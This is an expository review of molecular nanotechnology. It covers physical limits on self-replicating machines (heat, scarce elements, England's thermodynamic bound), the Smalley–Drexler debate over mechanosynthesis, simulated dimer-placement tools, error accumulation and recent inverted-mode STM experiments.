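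He first treated copying time as the only limit. His smallest replicator had 70 million atoms and would copy itself in 100 seconds. He also considered a copying time of one second, but thought it probably unachievable. Earth has about 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter, of which 23 per cent is carbon. At 100 seconds per copy, the descendants of one machine would turn all that carbon into replicators in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. This assumes that each part starts work as soon as it is finished. If parts wait until the whole machine is complete, the doubling formula gives about three hours.

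The replicators would also have to travel. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would take about a month to spread around the world from one place. Someone who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to about 40 minutes, so distance would slow an accidental release far more than a deliberate attack.

Waste heat is a stricter limit. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that typical molecular manufacturing would release about 100 MJ of heat per kilogram of product. The Earth radiates heat to space at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Any chosen limit on warming therefore sets a maximum rate of heat release and a minimum time to make a given mass of product.

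Consuming the biosphere would take about 20 months if the planet warmed by no more than about 4°C, which Freitas thought was near the threshold for immediate detection, and about seven months if its average temperature could rise to 27°C. In the seven-month case, the machines would multiply exponentially only until they weighed 5 × 10^10 kilograms, or 0.001 per cent of all living matter. After that, the heat limit would hold total production steady, and each of the last 17 or so doublings would take about twice as long as the one before. Even with the surface at the boiling point of water, the final doubling would take about 12 days. Drexler's 1986 warning of a biosphere reduced to dust "in a matter of days" would therefore require temperatures high enough to kill most living things before the replicators reached them.

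These times depend heavily on the 100 MJ figure. Drexler thought a factory with nearly reversible steps might waste only 0.1 MJ per kilogram, and the final doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling water. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and a machine able to digest every kind of organism would be unlikely to be the first to achieve it.

The 20-month figure also appears too long for replicators that consume only organisms. It corresponds to about 5 × 10^23 joules of waste heat, or 100 MJ per kilogram of living matter, but Freitas estimates that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10^23 joules. With a fifth of the heat to release, the replicators could finish in about four months for the same 4°C of warming.

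Freitas's fastest outdoor case is "gray dust", machines that need no food. They would float in the air, run on sunlight and consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, much like the machines in *AGI Ruin*. Ultraviolet light would destroy very small machines, so Freitas gave each one a graphite shield, which brought its radius to about 275 nanometres and its copying time to about 46 minutes. If the time needed to spread is ignored, the descendants of one machine would block out the sun in two days. Coverage would go from 1 per cent, which he thought existing instruments could detect, to complete darkness in three and a half hours. The machines would then be shading one another, so growth would become linear, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

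Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect every scenario he examined early enough to respond. For gray dust, that conclusion depends on much more sensitive dust detectors and a defensive fleet ready to launch. But the scenario assumes a machine that nobody has designed, and its energy budget does not show that such a machine could collect carbon dioxide or build its own parts from the gas.

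### The minimum heat of making a copy

Freitas's heat limit comes from particular designs. The physicist Jeremy England looked for a limit that would apply to any replicator. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, started from the fact that a process which gives off heat is harder to reverse than one which does not. He derived the inequality

q/kT + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here q is the heat released in making one copy, and Δs is the change in entropy, or disorder, as the ingredients become a copy, in units of Boltzmann's constant. Each replicator makes copies at rate g, and a new copy turns back into the exact ingredients it came from at rate δ. A replicator that copies itself faster or lasts longer must therefore release more heat, unless Δs increases enough to compensate.

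England applied this to an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and takes about four years to fall apart. The reaction must release at least about 0.3 eV of heat per copy, and it releases about 0.4 eV. DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 0.7 eV, more than the reaction releases. By this reckoning, a DNA molecule could not copy itself as quickly using the same reaction.

Diamond lasts far longer than either molecule, but this raises the minimum only slightly because the minimum grows with the logarithm of durability. Making a bond last a million times longer adds about 14 kT, or 0.36 eV, which is small compared with the 4 eV per atom needed to make diamond from carbon dioxide.

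For a bacterium, England had to estimate the chance that a new cell would turn back into food. He used the chance that all its peptide bonds, which link the amino acids in proteins, would break by themselves within one 20-minute division. The cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, each of which would take about 600 years to break. MIT News reported his conclusion that *E. coli* gives off about six times the minimum heat, so bacteria could grow much faster without violating the second law of thermodynamics. In his 2012 preprint of the same title, England had put the ratio below three.

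Other physicists disagree about how much England's relation shows. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived it by a different method and judged its physical basis credible. Saakian and Qian (2016), in *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III*, objected that a cell's death is not the reverse of its birth and cannot stand in for that reversal even in a rough estimate. They added that a living cell's metabolism gives off heat whether or not the cell is dividing.

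Kolchinsky (2024) went further in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, arguing that a system is not really replicating itself if its copies disappear mainly by turning back into their ingredients spontaneously, at a fixed rate per copy. Thermodynamics ties the rate of this reversal to the rate at which the ingredients form a copy without help from an existing copy, so new copies in such a system must also appear mainly by spontaneous assembly.

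Real replicators usually decay into something other than their original ingredients, and the rate of that decay does not depend on the heat released by copying. *E. coli* cells die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. When Kolchinsky put this rate into the inequality, the minimum heat fell to 7.6 kT, less than the energy a cell gets from one molecule of its fuel, ATP. The bacterium produces about 3.3 × 10^11 units of entropy per division, so the inequality holds but puts almost no limit on its growth.

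Kolchinsky's criticism undermines the claim that bacteria are within a factor of six of a physical limit on growth, but it doesn't affect the general link between heat and the chance of an exact reversal. Neither the original claim nor the criticism gives a reason why a replicator made of diamond or silica could not exist.

### Scarce elements

Replicators can run short of one element while they have plenty of energy and other materials. If an element must make up a fraction f of each replicator's mass, and the environment contains a mass M of that element in usable form, the total mass of replicators cannot exceed M/f. The element with the smallest M/f sets the limit.

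Iron, for example, is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, but so little of it is available in surface seawater that it limits the growth of algae in many parts of the open ocean. Algae need only traces of iron, for their enzymes. A machine made mostly of iron would need far more per unit of mass, so it would grow correspondingly less in the same water.

Freitas compared the composition of several of Drexler's designs with those of the Earth's crust and the human body, which he used as a sample of living matter. Sulphur was the scarcest element relative to need. It makes up as much as 8 per cent of some designs but 0.2 per cent of the body, and collecting it could make copying up to 41 times slower. The factor was as high as 19 for nitrogen and 13 for phosphorus. Slowed 41 times, a machine that could otherwise copy itself in 100 seconds would take more than an hour, which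 is longer than a well-fed bacterium needs.

Designers could avoid much of this by choosing other elements, as Freitas did for gray dust, but the choice of material also restricts where a replicator can multiply. Carbon is about 700 times more concentrated in living things than in the crust, while aluminium is common in rock and almost absent from organisms. A diamond machine would have to take its carbon mainly from air, water or organisms, and a sapphire machine would need aluminium from soil or rock.

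### Comparison with bacteria and plants

Drexler's replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is only slightly faster than a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes. Both figures assume ideal conditions. The bacterium needs a rich broth, and Freitas and Merkle quote a description of Drexler's machines sitting in "a special chemical bath" that supplies fuel and raw materials. Outside such conditions, bacteria spend much of their time short of food, and a machine would face the same shortage.

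The computer scientist Nick Szabo suspects a general trade-off between a replicator's speed and its self-sufficiency. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, he notes that bacteria depend on other organisms for food, and suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly. This observation about life need not hold for every possible machine, but a machine that makes all its own ingredients must also build and copy the equipment for doing so, which adds to the copying time.

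Plants would be easier to outgrow than bacteria. Land plants add an average of 0.43 kilograms of carbon per square metre per year, according to figures Freitas cites, and the most productive areas reach about 1.5. The 10 per cent solar replicator would add 19 kilograms, or about 6 if each kilogram took 100 MJ to make. Drexler was therefore right, on energy alone, that artificial plants with leaves like solar cells could outgrow real ones. But shortages of water and nutrients also limit real plants' growth, and a machine might face shortages of its own.

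There is enough energy for inorganic replicators to multiply, but they would lose most of the advantage over bacteria that the doubling formula seems to imply. The growth of any replicator in the open is eventually limited by the rate at which light, food and its scarcest element arrive. Inorganic replicators could still have an advantage over plants, but only if they could turn sunlight and carbon dioxide into copies of themselves at roughly the assumed efficiency, which depends on whether their chemistry works.

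## Placing atoms by mechanical force: barriers, selectivity and errors

To copy itself, a rigid replicator would have to bond reactive groups to chosen sites, and let go of them, millions of times. In 2001 Smalley argued that this could not work because of two problems, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers".

### Smalley's two objections

The fat-fingers problem is a lack of space. Freitas and Merkle quote Smalley's claim that in an ordinary reaction, five to fifteen atoms near the reaction site move together in a region no more than a nanometre across. To control the reaction completely, a machine would need a manipulator for each of these atoms. The manipulators would also be made of atoms, and Smalley held that "there just isn't enough room" for them all.

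The sticky-fingers problem is that a manipulator's atoms would bond to the atom they were moving, so it would "often be impossible to release" that atom in the right place. Smalley called both problems fundamental, meaning that better engineering would not remove them.

Freitas and Merkle answer the first objection by pointing out that many reactions involve only two reactants. One can sit on a surface while a single probe tip brings the other to it, as Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had already done with a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), an instrument that images and moves atoms with a fine probe. This does not quite answer Smalley's objection, because he was counting atoms, and two reactants can easily contain fifteen. Freitas and Merkle also offer a fallback, in which ordinary chemistry makes parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk and the machine only has to join them.

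Their answer to the second objection is the ribosome, which adds amino acids to a growing protein one at a time without sticking to them. This disproves any claim that a molecular machine can never release what it places. But the ribosome joins flexible molecules in water, so it is weak evidence that a diamond tool in a vacuum would release a carbon atom.

### What Drexler and Smalley left unanswered

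*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men in Chemical & Engineering News. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers for gripping individual atoms. His machines would position reactive molecules, whose atoms need no gripping because they are already bonded to their neighbours. If an arrangement gave the wrong product, designers would change the position, the reactants or the surrounding groups, or choose a different product.

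Smalley took this as agreement that fingers could not work, then argued that larger building blocks would be even harder to control. Pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, he wrote, but usually the wrong one. The right reaction requires many atoms to move in a coordinated way, and a robot arm controls only a few directions of motion. He thought only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. In his view, a tool with enough control would have to resemble an enzyme and would therefore need a liquid such as water.

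Smalley never explained why atoms that are already bonded to their neighbours need separate control, and he gave no energy or rate for any reaction he expected to go wrong. The magazine had printed a specific reaction that he could have criticised. In Drexler's drawing, a tool carries a carbene, a carbon atom with two electrons free for bonding, and pushes it into a strained double bond on the workpiece. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond between tool and carbon, and pulls to break the other half. The twist addresses the sticky-fingers problem by weakening the tool's grip at the moment of release.

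Drexler's argument also had gaps. He claimed that "suitably chosen reactants" would allow millions of steps per second with the reliability of a computer's digital switches, but he did not list the reactants and referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the analysis. Smalley had also asked how a machine would detect errors and replace damaged tools. Drexler answered by citing computers, noise margins and redundancy. These help once a machine has detected a failure, but they do not explain how it would detect one misplaced carbon atom.

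Mechanosynthesis might still work with a short list of reactions. The ribosome uses essentially one bond-forming reaction and twenty standard amino acids to make every protein in a cell. *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* similarly proposes nine tools for building diamond. The three main tools remove hydrogen, add hydrogen and place pairs of carbon atoms, and the other six are auxiliary. This answer is much more specific than the one in Drexler's letters, though it consists of calculations. *Horizontal Ge-Substituted Polymantane-Based C2 Dimer Placement Tooltip Motifs for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2006) acknowledges that no single tool could make every structure.

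### One placement step on an energy diagram

An energy diagram for a placement step plots the combined energy of the tool and workpiece against the distance between them, starting with the loaded tool far from the surface.

Mechanical force can remove the activation barrier to forming a new bond as the tool approaches. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) gives a calculated example in which a molecule on a surface pulls a hydrogen atom off a silicon probe. At the larger of two separations, the barrier is about 1.2 eV, so the transfer would take around five months at room temperature. At a critical smaller separation, there is no barrier, and the hydrogen moves downhill in energy to the molecule.

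Once the new bond forms, the system releases energy as heat. The transferred group is now bonded to both the tool and the workpiece. Withdrawing the tool stretches both sets of bonds until one breaks. The group stays on the workpiece, as intended, only if its bonds to the tool break first. Otherwise the tool carries it away again and leaves the workpiece unchanged, a form of the sticky-fingers problem.

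If the wrong outcome has a barrier higher than the right one by an amount ΔE, and the two reactions otherwise attempt to happen equally often, then

wrong outcomes / right outcomes = exp(−ΔE/kT)

At room temperature, a difference of 0.12 eV between the energy barriers of the intended and unwanted reactions gives about one failure in 100, 0.36 eV about one in a million, and 0.54 eV about one in a billion. These differences are small compared with the 3.6 eV needed to break a carbon–carbon bond, so high reliability is chemically reasonable. But it is difficult to predict, because an error of 0.14 eV in a calculated barrier changes the predicted failure rate by a factor of about 200.

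In *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2003), Merkle and Freitas expected roughly that accuracy from their own calculations. They argued that this limited accuracy would matter less than in ordinary chemistry, because the tool meets the workpiece only at the right place and in the right orientation, which rules out most alternative reactions. This is true of reactions at other sites, but accurate positioning does not remove the competition over which bond breaks, because that takes place at the correct site.

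### The carbon-dimer tools

Merkle and Freitas designed a tool to place a dimer, a pair of carbon atoms joined by a triple bond. A triple-bonded pair normally lies in a straight line with the atoms on either side. In the tool, two supporting atoms at the tip of a small diamond-like cage hold the dimer bent at about 120 degrees. This strain makes the dimer more likely to bond with a surface. The supporting atoms are silicon, germanium, tin or lead, which usually bond to carbon less strongly than another carbon atom does, so the dimer should detach more easily.

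Removing the dimer from the tool into empty space would take 8.8 eV with silicon, 7.8 with germanium, 7.2 with tin and 6.1 with lead. Even the lead tool would keep its dimer at room temperature for about 10^90 seconds if nothing touched it. A tool can therefore bind the dimer weakly enough for the surface to pull it off, yet strongly enough not to lose it on the way there.

The 2003 paper modelled the tool alone. A follow-up study added a bare diamond surface, and Zyvex Labs' *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, a patent, contains its results. They can be set out as an energy diagram, with the loaded tool far from the surface as zero:

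| State | Silicon tool (eV) | Germanium tool (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded tool, separate from the surface | 0 | 0 |
| Dimer bonded to both tool and surface | −3.53 | −3.69 |
| Empty tool withdrawn, dimer left on the surface | +1.85 | +0.66 |

Contact releases about 3.5 eV, so getting the dimer to bond is not a problem. Withdrawing the tool and leaving the dimer behind takes 5.4 eV with the silicon tool or 4.35 eV with the germanium tool, which the machine can supply by pulling. Even if the machine recovered none of this work, the silicon tool would use about 22 MJ per kilogram of carbon, well below the 100 MJ per kilogram that Drexler allowed for waste heat.

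Withdrawing the tool with the dimer still attached takes only about 3.5 to 3.7 eV, because this returns everything to the starting state. Zyvex Labs called the result unexpected and concluded that the tools would be better at removing dimers than at depositing them.

The study then simulated withdrawing each tool five times. The silicon tool kept its dimer every time, and the germanium tool left its dimer on the surface once. Five trials are too few to measure a success rate. One success in five is compatible with a true rate from below 1 per cent to about 70 per cent, and a tool that worked 40 per cent of the time would fail all five trials about one time in 13.

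Zyvex Labs attributed the germanium tool's success to heat. Depositing the dimer required about 1 eV of extra energy, and the simulated atoms together had some 17 eV of internal energy. This comparison is misleading because the 17 eV was spread over roughly 250 atoms, and very little of it would normally be available at one bond. If heat alone determined which of the two final states occurred, the 0.66 eV difference in the table would mean that about one attempt in 100 billion deposited the dimer.

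The speed of the pull is a more likely explanation. While the gap is small, the dimer can hop between the tool and the surface, and it tends to end up wherever its energy is lower. If the gap widens before the dimer can hop, the outcome depends on which bonds break first under tension, and these may not be the bonds with the lower total energy. Each simulation lasted a trillionth of a second. A machine performing a million operations per second would have a million times longer for each one, so the simulated result may not apply to it.

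The next paper in the series, *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006), was much more favourable. It simulated the withdrawal in steps and reported that the germanium tool worked at temperatures up to 300 kelvin. In the simulations, this tool could also place two dimers with a gap between them and then fit a third into the gap. The silicon tool was uncontrollable at 300 kelvin but workable at 80. The tin tool deposited its dimer reliably but came away distorted.

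The silicon tool worked better when cooled to 80 kelvin, which suggests that the mechanical path determined where the dimer went, or that the earlier energies were wrong. If thermal equilibrium had determined it, and leaving the dimer on the surface required energy, cooling would have made deposits rarer. The later result is therefore possible, but it does not show that the germanium tool would succeed in nearly every attempt at a machine's working speed.

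The energies are uncertain by more than the 0.14 eV that Merkle and Freitas expected. If the germanium tool binds the dimer with an energy of 7.8 eV and the full placement is 0.66 eV uphill, the surface must bind it with about 7.1 eV. The figures for silicon imply almost the same value. However, in *Growth of (110) diamond using pure dicarbon*, Sternberg, Kaukonen and colleagues calculated that the same bare diamond surface binds a dimer with 8 to 10 eV. With these surface energies, placement would be downhill for the germanium tool at every site and for the silicon tool at some. The two groups used different approximations, so combining their numbers gives only a rough indication, but it leaves open whether the step is uphill at all.

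The tools also react with one another. The patent reports that one germanium tool can pull two hydrogen atoms off another, which leaves the first tool's dimer useless for placement. The barrier is only 0.48 eV, which is easy to cross at room temperature, so a machine would have to keep its loaded tools apart. Each used tool also needs a new dimer, which it can get by reacting with acetylene and then losing two hydrogen atoms. Under the conditions considered in the patent, the acetylene reaction would take about 600,000 years for a single silicon tool at room temperature, but only 40 seconds at 600 kelvin. A factory could have a hot compartment for this reaction, but the compartment would be another mechanism to build and copy.

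### Thermal motion and positioning error

Even a perfect reaction produces a defect if it happens at the wrong site. Heat makes every part of a machine vibrate, and the size of the vibration depends on stiffness, the force needed to push a part a given distance out of place. A part held with stiffness k_s moves in any one direction with a standard deviation of

σ = √(kT/k_s)

At a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, a force of one billionth of a newton moves the part 0.1 nanometres. At 300 kelvin, thermal motion gives the part's position a standard deviation (σ) of 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond.

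The likelihood of finding the part at a distance x from its intended position, relative to finding it exactly there, is

exp(−k_s x²/2kT)

For x = 0.1 nanometres and the same stiffness, this factor is about 6 in a million. Doubling the stiffness doubles the exponent, which squares the factor to about 3 in 100 billion. Halving the absolute temperature has the same effect. Stiff materials attract Drexler and his successors because a modest gain in stiffness makes large errors much rarer.

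How much stiffness a machine needs depends on how far off a tool can be and still produce the right result. *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* found that an isolated dimer would tolerate an error of 0.05 nanometres across the grooves in the diamond surface and 0.1 nanometres along them. For a dimer that had to fit between two others, the tolerance along the groove fell to 0.03 nanometres. Applying the formula for σ to these three distances gives:

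| Tolerance (nm) | Chance of exceeding it at 10 N/m and 300 K | Stiffness for a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 1 in a million | 10 N/m |
| 0.05 | 1.4 per cent | 40 N/m |
| 0.03 | 14 per cent | 110 N/m |

A support easily stiff enough to place one dimer on an empty surface could therefore miss about one time in seven when filling a gap. The table treats the tolerance as a sharp limit, but the surface might pull a slightly displaced dimer into place, or the wrong site might capture it.

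Vibration at the tip of the tool adds to the positioning error. A Zyvex Labs patent reports simulations in which the dimer at the end of a diamond probe strayed by about 0.031 nanometres on the silicon tool and 0.046 on the germanium tool. Avoiding the nearest defect required an accuracy between 0.054 and 0.066 nanometres. The patent calls the tools' accuracy "only marginally adequate" at room temperature and describes misplacement as a significant concern. Germanium releases the dimer more easily than silicon because its bonds to carbon are weaker, but those bonds are also less stiff, so using germanium eases the sticky-fingers problem while increasing the positioning error.

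Designers can recover some of the loss. Part III found that adding a crossbar to the handle in its most flexible direction halved the dimer's positional uncertainty, equivalent to making the tool four times stiffer.

Most of these calculations treat the far end of the tool as fixed. Jones objects in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* that simulation software can attach a structure to fixed points in space, but a real machine's supports and mountings would be "just as wobbly" as its moving parts. He accepts that *Nanosystems* has the right method for calculating thermal noise, but complains that the book applies it to only one engineering design, a positioning arm whose tip strays by less than the diameter of an atom. He considers that precision necessary for the machine to work, but not obviously sufficient.

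The effect of flexible supports is easy to estimate. If the tool, its support and the workpiece behave like springs joined end to end, their combined stiffness K is given by

1/K = 1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + 1/k₃

Three parts joined end to end, each with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, have a combined stiffness of only 3.3 newtons per metre. The standard deviation rises from 0.02 to 0.035 nanometres, and the relative likelihood of a 0.1-nanometre error rises from 6 in a million to nearly 2 in 100. Each part would need a stiffness of 30 newtons per metre to restore the original accuracy.

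Long parts increase positioning error because they act as levers. If an arm 100 nanometres long tilts at its base by 0.0003 radians, less than a fiftieth of a degree, its tip moves 0.03 nanometres, which is the whole tolerance for filling a gap. A stiff arm also helps little if the workpiece is a long, partly built structure that sways on its mounting.

None of this rules out accurate placement. Designers could use thicker supports, clamp the workpiece close to the reaction site or run the machine cold. But these measures add mass or take up space near the tool, where Smalley said there was little room. As a test, Jones proposes simulating a fairly complex machine at a realistic temperature, with its mounting also free to vibrate.

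### How errors accumulate

If every step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that n steps all succeed is p^n. With a success rate of 93 per cent, 100 steps all succeed only 0.07 per cent of the time. This arithmetic has begun to matter in practice now that Cowie (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, and 46 co-authors have built carbon structures in the laboratory. For longer jobs the required success rate is far higher:

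| Failures per step | 100 steps all succeed | 10,000 steps | 20 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 100 | 0.07% | effectively never | effectively never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.005% | effectively never |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99% | 0.0000002% |
| 1 in a billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 98% |

Building Drexler's small assembler would take twenty million steps if each step placed one atom. The real number would differ because a dimer tool places two atoms at a time, while other tools have to remove and replace hydrogen. The assembler might also work with some atoms out of place, although a defect in a bearing surface would probably do more harm than one deep inside a support.

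These figures apply to a machine that never checks its work. Checking makes a large difference if a failed step leaves the site unchanged, as when a dimer tool comes away still loaded, because the machine can try again. At a 93 per cent success rate, 100 placements would then take about 108 attempts. Even at the germanium tool's rate of one success in five, each dimer would take five attempts on average. Zyvex Labs adds the essential condition that the four failures must not damage the tool or the surface.

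The machine also has to detect failures. Suppose it inspects every placement, detects 99 per cent of the failures and repeats those steps. Undetected failures then fall from 7 per cent of placements to less than 0.1 per cent, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 0.07 per cent to about 93 per cent. An STM can inspect a surface, but a small assembler would need its own sensor. Inspection would also slow production, halving its speed if checking took as long as placing.

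A dimer bonded in the wrong place is more serious than one that fails to transfer, because it usually will not correct itself. On another face of diamond, the calculated barriers to a dimer's movement are 2 to 3 eV, high enough to hold it in place almost indefinitely at room temperature. A misplaced dimer must be pulled off, but it may be bonded more tightly than a correctly placed one or be out of reach under later layers. The silicon and germanium tools might help, since the first simulations found them better at removing dimers than at placing them. The US Department of Energy has described a project with a similar aim, in which a reactive molecule removes defect atoms one by one from a silicon probe tip until the tip has the intended shape. Every repair is another mechanosynthetic step with its own failure rate, so repair only helps if it fixes more defects than it creates.

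Testing finished parts is another way to stop errors from accumulating. Suppose a machine has 20 parts of a million atoms each, and one atom placement in a million fails. Only about one in 500 million attempts to build the whole machine would produce a flawless copy, but 37 per cent of the individual parts would be flawless. If a test could identify them, the factory would make about 2.7 parts for every one it kept, and could assemble the good ones. This favours a nanofactory, which joins separate blocks, over a machine that has to build its copy in one continuous piece. The test would have to detect a single harmful defect among a million atoms, perhaps by running the part to see whether it works.

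Cells use both checking and repair. An enzyme copying DNA inserts about one wrong base in 100,000. It checks each base it adds and cuts out most mistakes, which reduces the error rate to about one in ten million. Other enzymes then search the new strand for mismatches and correct them, lowering the rate to between one in a billion and one in ten billion. Without checking or repair, a bacterium with 4.6 million base pairs would make about 46 mistakes each time it copied its DNA.

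A machine with the higher of those two final error rates would complete 20 million steps without a mistake 98 per cent of the time. But DNA is easier to check, because the old strand sits beside the new one and shows what each base should be. A diamond workpiece has no such template, so the machine would have to compare its sensor readings with a stored design.

Protein synthesis is far less accurate. A ribosome inserts roughly one wrong amino acid in every 1,000 to 10,000, so between 3 and 26 per cent of proteins 300 amino acids long contain at least one mistake. At the same error rates, a rigid assembler made in 20 million steps would contain between 2,000 and 20,000 misplaced atoms. Cells tolerate such errors in their proteins because many substitutions do little harm, most proteins exist in many copies, and the cell breaks down many of the faulty ones. Drexler's assembler would need spare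 parts for similar protection, which would increase the number of atoms it had to place.

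## What experiments on placing single atoms have shown

The success rates for diamond tools come from computer simulations. Experimenters were moving single atoms years before anyone simulated a dimer tool, but most of their work does not test Smalley's objections. A proper test has to make or break a chosen covalent bond by force alone, using a tool of known structure.

### Early experiments with scanning probes

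In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM slid xenon atoms across a nickel surface with the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope. Xenon binds only weakly to nickel, so the tip did not have to break a covalent bond. By 1995 researchers were also using the microscope's current to knock hydrogen atoms off silicon. They could then let a gas react at the exposed sites, and others later used this method to make single-atom transistors. The method breaks and forms covalent bonds, but the energy comes from electrons rather than mechanical force. The gas molecules also arrive in random orientations, as *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* points out.

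An atomic force microscope senses the force between its tip and a surface, and needs no current. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used one to remove single silicon atoms from a surface by pressing gently on them, and to put a single atom into a vacancy. In 2017 Taleana Huff and colleagues used force to bond single hydrogen atoms to silicon. Cowie cites both experiments as earlier work on vertical manipulation, but adds that nobody had found a reliable way to build larger structures outward from a surface.

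### Moriarty's attempt on diamond

The physicist Philip Moriarty, whose group at the University of Nottingham had spent about a decade manipulating single molecules, wanted the proponents of molecular manufacturing to propose an experiment he could try. Freitas had published a plan for making the first diamond tool. The plan was to grow diamond from a gas around a tool molecule, forming an upside-down pyramid large enough to serve as a handle.

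Moriarty criticised the plan in an eight-page letter to Chris Phoenix. According to Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, he doubted that diamond would grow in the required shape. Phoenix replied that Freitas had a second method, lowering a broken microscope tip onto the tool molecule so that the two stuck together. Moriarty answered that Freitas himself had called the result "an inferior tool", because nobody could properly control how many molecules would attach or where.

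Drexler's supporters tended to say that if a proposed reaction failed, designers would try another. Jones objected that every system designers discard takes them further from a machine that can build any chemically possible arrangement of atoms. The supporters' answer is reasonable if the aim is one working set of reactions for one material, but it doesn't help predict whether finding that set will take ten years or prove impossible.

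Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, wrote that nobody had carried out even the most basic reaction in *Nanosystems*, the mechanical removal of a single hydrogen atom, and that there was no experimental programme to develop such reactions. He thought the book lacked a "machine language", meaning the detailed chemistry for a particular material. He expected chemists could work this out for only a narrow range of materials.

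Moriarty then obtained funding to try the experiments himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reported that the diamond work was going badly and the silicon work somewhat better. His group pressed on dimers, the tilted pairs of atoms that form the silicon surface, and made them flip to the opposite tilt. They used force alone, but the flip only changed the angle of a bond without breaking it. Moriarty remained sceptical that anyone could scale the method up to make large objects from arbitrary materials. He also thought that Smalley had "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis" and that Smalley's chemical objections were flawed.

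In 2023 the blogger titotal, examining the diamondoid scenario, judged the field to be fairly dead, and little published work contradicted that at the time. However, Freitas, Merkle and several chemists obtained a patent on mechanosynthesis the same year, and experiments by a company that employs many of them have since made titotal's judgment out of date.

### How inverted-mode STM works

An ordinary STM scans a surface with a sharp metal tip. Experimenters rarely know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, and contact with the surface can rearrange them. That is a serious problem if the tip is also meant to take part in a reaction.

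CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reversed the arrangement. In its inverted-mode STM, the sharp object is a molecule of known structure standing on a flat silicon surface. The moving probe is a silicon chip whose blunt end is also the workpiece.

To make the chip, CBN etches a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall and heats it to 1,200°C for five minutes. The heat cleans the point and rounds it to a radius of about a thousandth of a millimetre, leaving a flat terrace tens of nanometres across at the top. For many experiments, the company then covers the terrace with hydrogen, which makes the silicon much less reactive. It can repeat the heat treatment at least a dozen times.

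The molecule has an adamantane cage in which one germanium atom replaces a carbon atom. Three legs attach the cage to the flat surface. On top, the germanium atom holds a pair of carbon atoms capped by an iodine atom. Many of the molecules land in the wrong position, but operators can ignore them because the upright ones are taller and produce a recognisable image.

The December 2025 paper describes how operators use such a molecule to remove a hydrogen atom from the chip:

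1. They scan the chip over the surface. Current flows through each upright molecule in turn, and each one produces an image of the chip's flat end.
2. They choose a molecule and raise the voltage from about 3.2 volts to around 4, which knocks off the iodine and exposes a highly reactive carbon atom.
3. They line this atom up with the chosen hydrogen atom and set the voltage to zero.
4. They move the chip 0.2 nanometres towards the molecule, pull it back and scan again. If nothing has changed, they repeat this, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time.
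5. When the molecule's image of the chip changes, they move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the same site.

In step 5, the machine can check the product after every reaction because the next tool is also a microscope tip. This solves, at least on a laboratory scale, a problem that Drexler's letters to Smalley left open. The evidence for step 2 is also good, because ultraviolet light, which breaks carbon-iodine bonds, produces the same change in the molecules' height and image quality.

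In 27 of 28 trials, the molecule removed exactly one hydrogen atom, but in only 20 of those was it the intended atom. In the remaining trial, the molecule appears to have broken between approaches, and the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area. CBN then tried to remove a second hydrogen atom near the first. All 24 attempts removed a single atom, and 21 produced the intended pair of sites.

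The chemistry was therefore more reliable than the positioning. Allowing for errors in both, an attempt to make a pair of exposed sites in the right places would succeed about 62 per cent of the time. Operators can correct some misplaced sites by scanning, which can make an exposed site hop to the neighbouring atom of the same dimer.

Within twenty years of Moriarty saying that no one had carried out the basic reaction described in *Nanosystems*, researchers had done it on silicon. Moriarty had also asked for it to be done on diamond, which no one has yet achieved.

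### Adding carbon to hydrogen-covered silicon

The second preprint, dated 27 May 2026, reports the reverse operation, in which the molecule leaves its two carbon atoms on the chip. Cowie's team worked at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero.

The atoms on this silicon surface form parallel rows with troughs between them. Operators first used a voltage pulse to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough, leaving two silicon atoms, each with a free bond. They then positioned an activated molecule under the midpoint between these two silicon atoms, set the voltage to zero and brought the surfaces together as before.

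According to the team's simulations, one carbon atom bonds to a silicon atom on the chip as the chip approaches. When the chip withdraws, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair briefly stands upright on the chip. The pair then tips over the trough and bonds to the second silicon atom.

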